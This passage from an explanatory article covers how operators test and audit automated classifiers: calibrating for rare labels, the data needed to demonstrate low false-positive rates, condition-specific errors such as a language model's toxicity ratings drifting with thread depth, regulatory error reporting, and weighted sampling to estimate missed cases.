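Calibrating each label separately solves this problem but requires enough examples of the rare label. For a 99% hit rate on guns, the developer needs at least 99 calibration pictures of guns. With fewer, the method has to include "gun" in every set. Even with enough pictures, many harmless images may get the set {gun, no gun}, and a person has to look at each one.

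### Testing before use

Testing can remove errors before they reach anyone, as it did when Google found that its Nest camera mistook some Black people for animals. But showing that a rare error is rare takes a lot of data. If a system makes no errors on $n$ independent harmless cases, its true false-positive rate $p$ could still be as high as the value that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad p = \frac{3}{n}$$

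with 95% confidence. A detector of something that occurs once in 1,000 cases needs a false-positive rate of about one in 9,000 for 90% of its alarms to be right. To demonstrate that rate, a vendor would need about 27,000 harmless cases without a single false alarm. These should come from the places where customers will use the system, since a clean result in a showroom says little about a badly lit school entrance.

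High overall agreement with human labels can also hide errors that occur under particular conditions. In Yue's study, a version of Haiku that rated comments' toxicity from 0 to 100 agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma did. But Haiku's toxicity ratings rose deeper in a thread, while Gemma's and the crowd's fell. Tests therefore have to measure errors separately for conditions in which they might differ, such as lighting, dialect or a comment's position in a discussion.

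### Publishing error rates from the field

Regulators have begun to require tests and reports, but there is little evidence yet that this reduces errors. The FTC's order against Rite Aid requires regular testing only if the company uses a biometric security system again, so there are no results to judge. Rite Aid had already stopped using facial recognition in 2020, before the order banned it for five years, so the ban didn't end the false matches.

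US regulators require crash reports for certain automated cars, and a 2023 recall covered Teslas that went straight on from turn-only lanes. Drivers complained of the same behaviour in 2025, so the recall didn't eliminate the problem. The complaints don't show whether it lowered the error rate, because more people were probably using the software by then.

Meta's published precision on Instagram rose between late 2025 and mid-2026. This is encouraging, but publishing the figures may not have caused the rise. Meta may also have changed which posts it removes, and there is no comparable company that didn't publish its precision to compare it with. The breast-cancer case is a clearer example of outside scrutiny changing a system. After the Oversight Board took up the removed post, Instagram improved its text detection and sent more such posts to human reviewers instead of removing them.

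Operators can measure precision by checking their alerts, but to find missed cases they must check material the classifier passed. A purely random sample wastes effort when misses are rare. Suppose a forum's insult classifier leaves 10,000 posts unflagged, 400 of them with scores just below the threshold. Moderators could check a random half of the 400 and one in 50 of the other 9,600, or 392 posts in all. Each missed insult in the first group counts as two, and each in the second as 50. The estimated number of missed insults is right on average, even if the classifier's scores are poor, because the moderators know each post's chance of selection.

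Yue uses a more refined version of this idea to correct trends measured by language models. In simulated audits with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, its margins of error were about a quarter narrower than those of a standard method that samples uniformly. A thousand labels were enough to show that Haiku's rising trend was false. Most companies that moderate posts already pay people to label far more than that, so the main extra work is choosing some of the posts at random and publishing the result.
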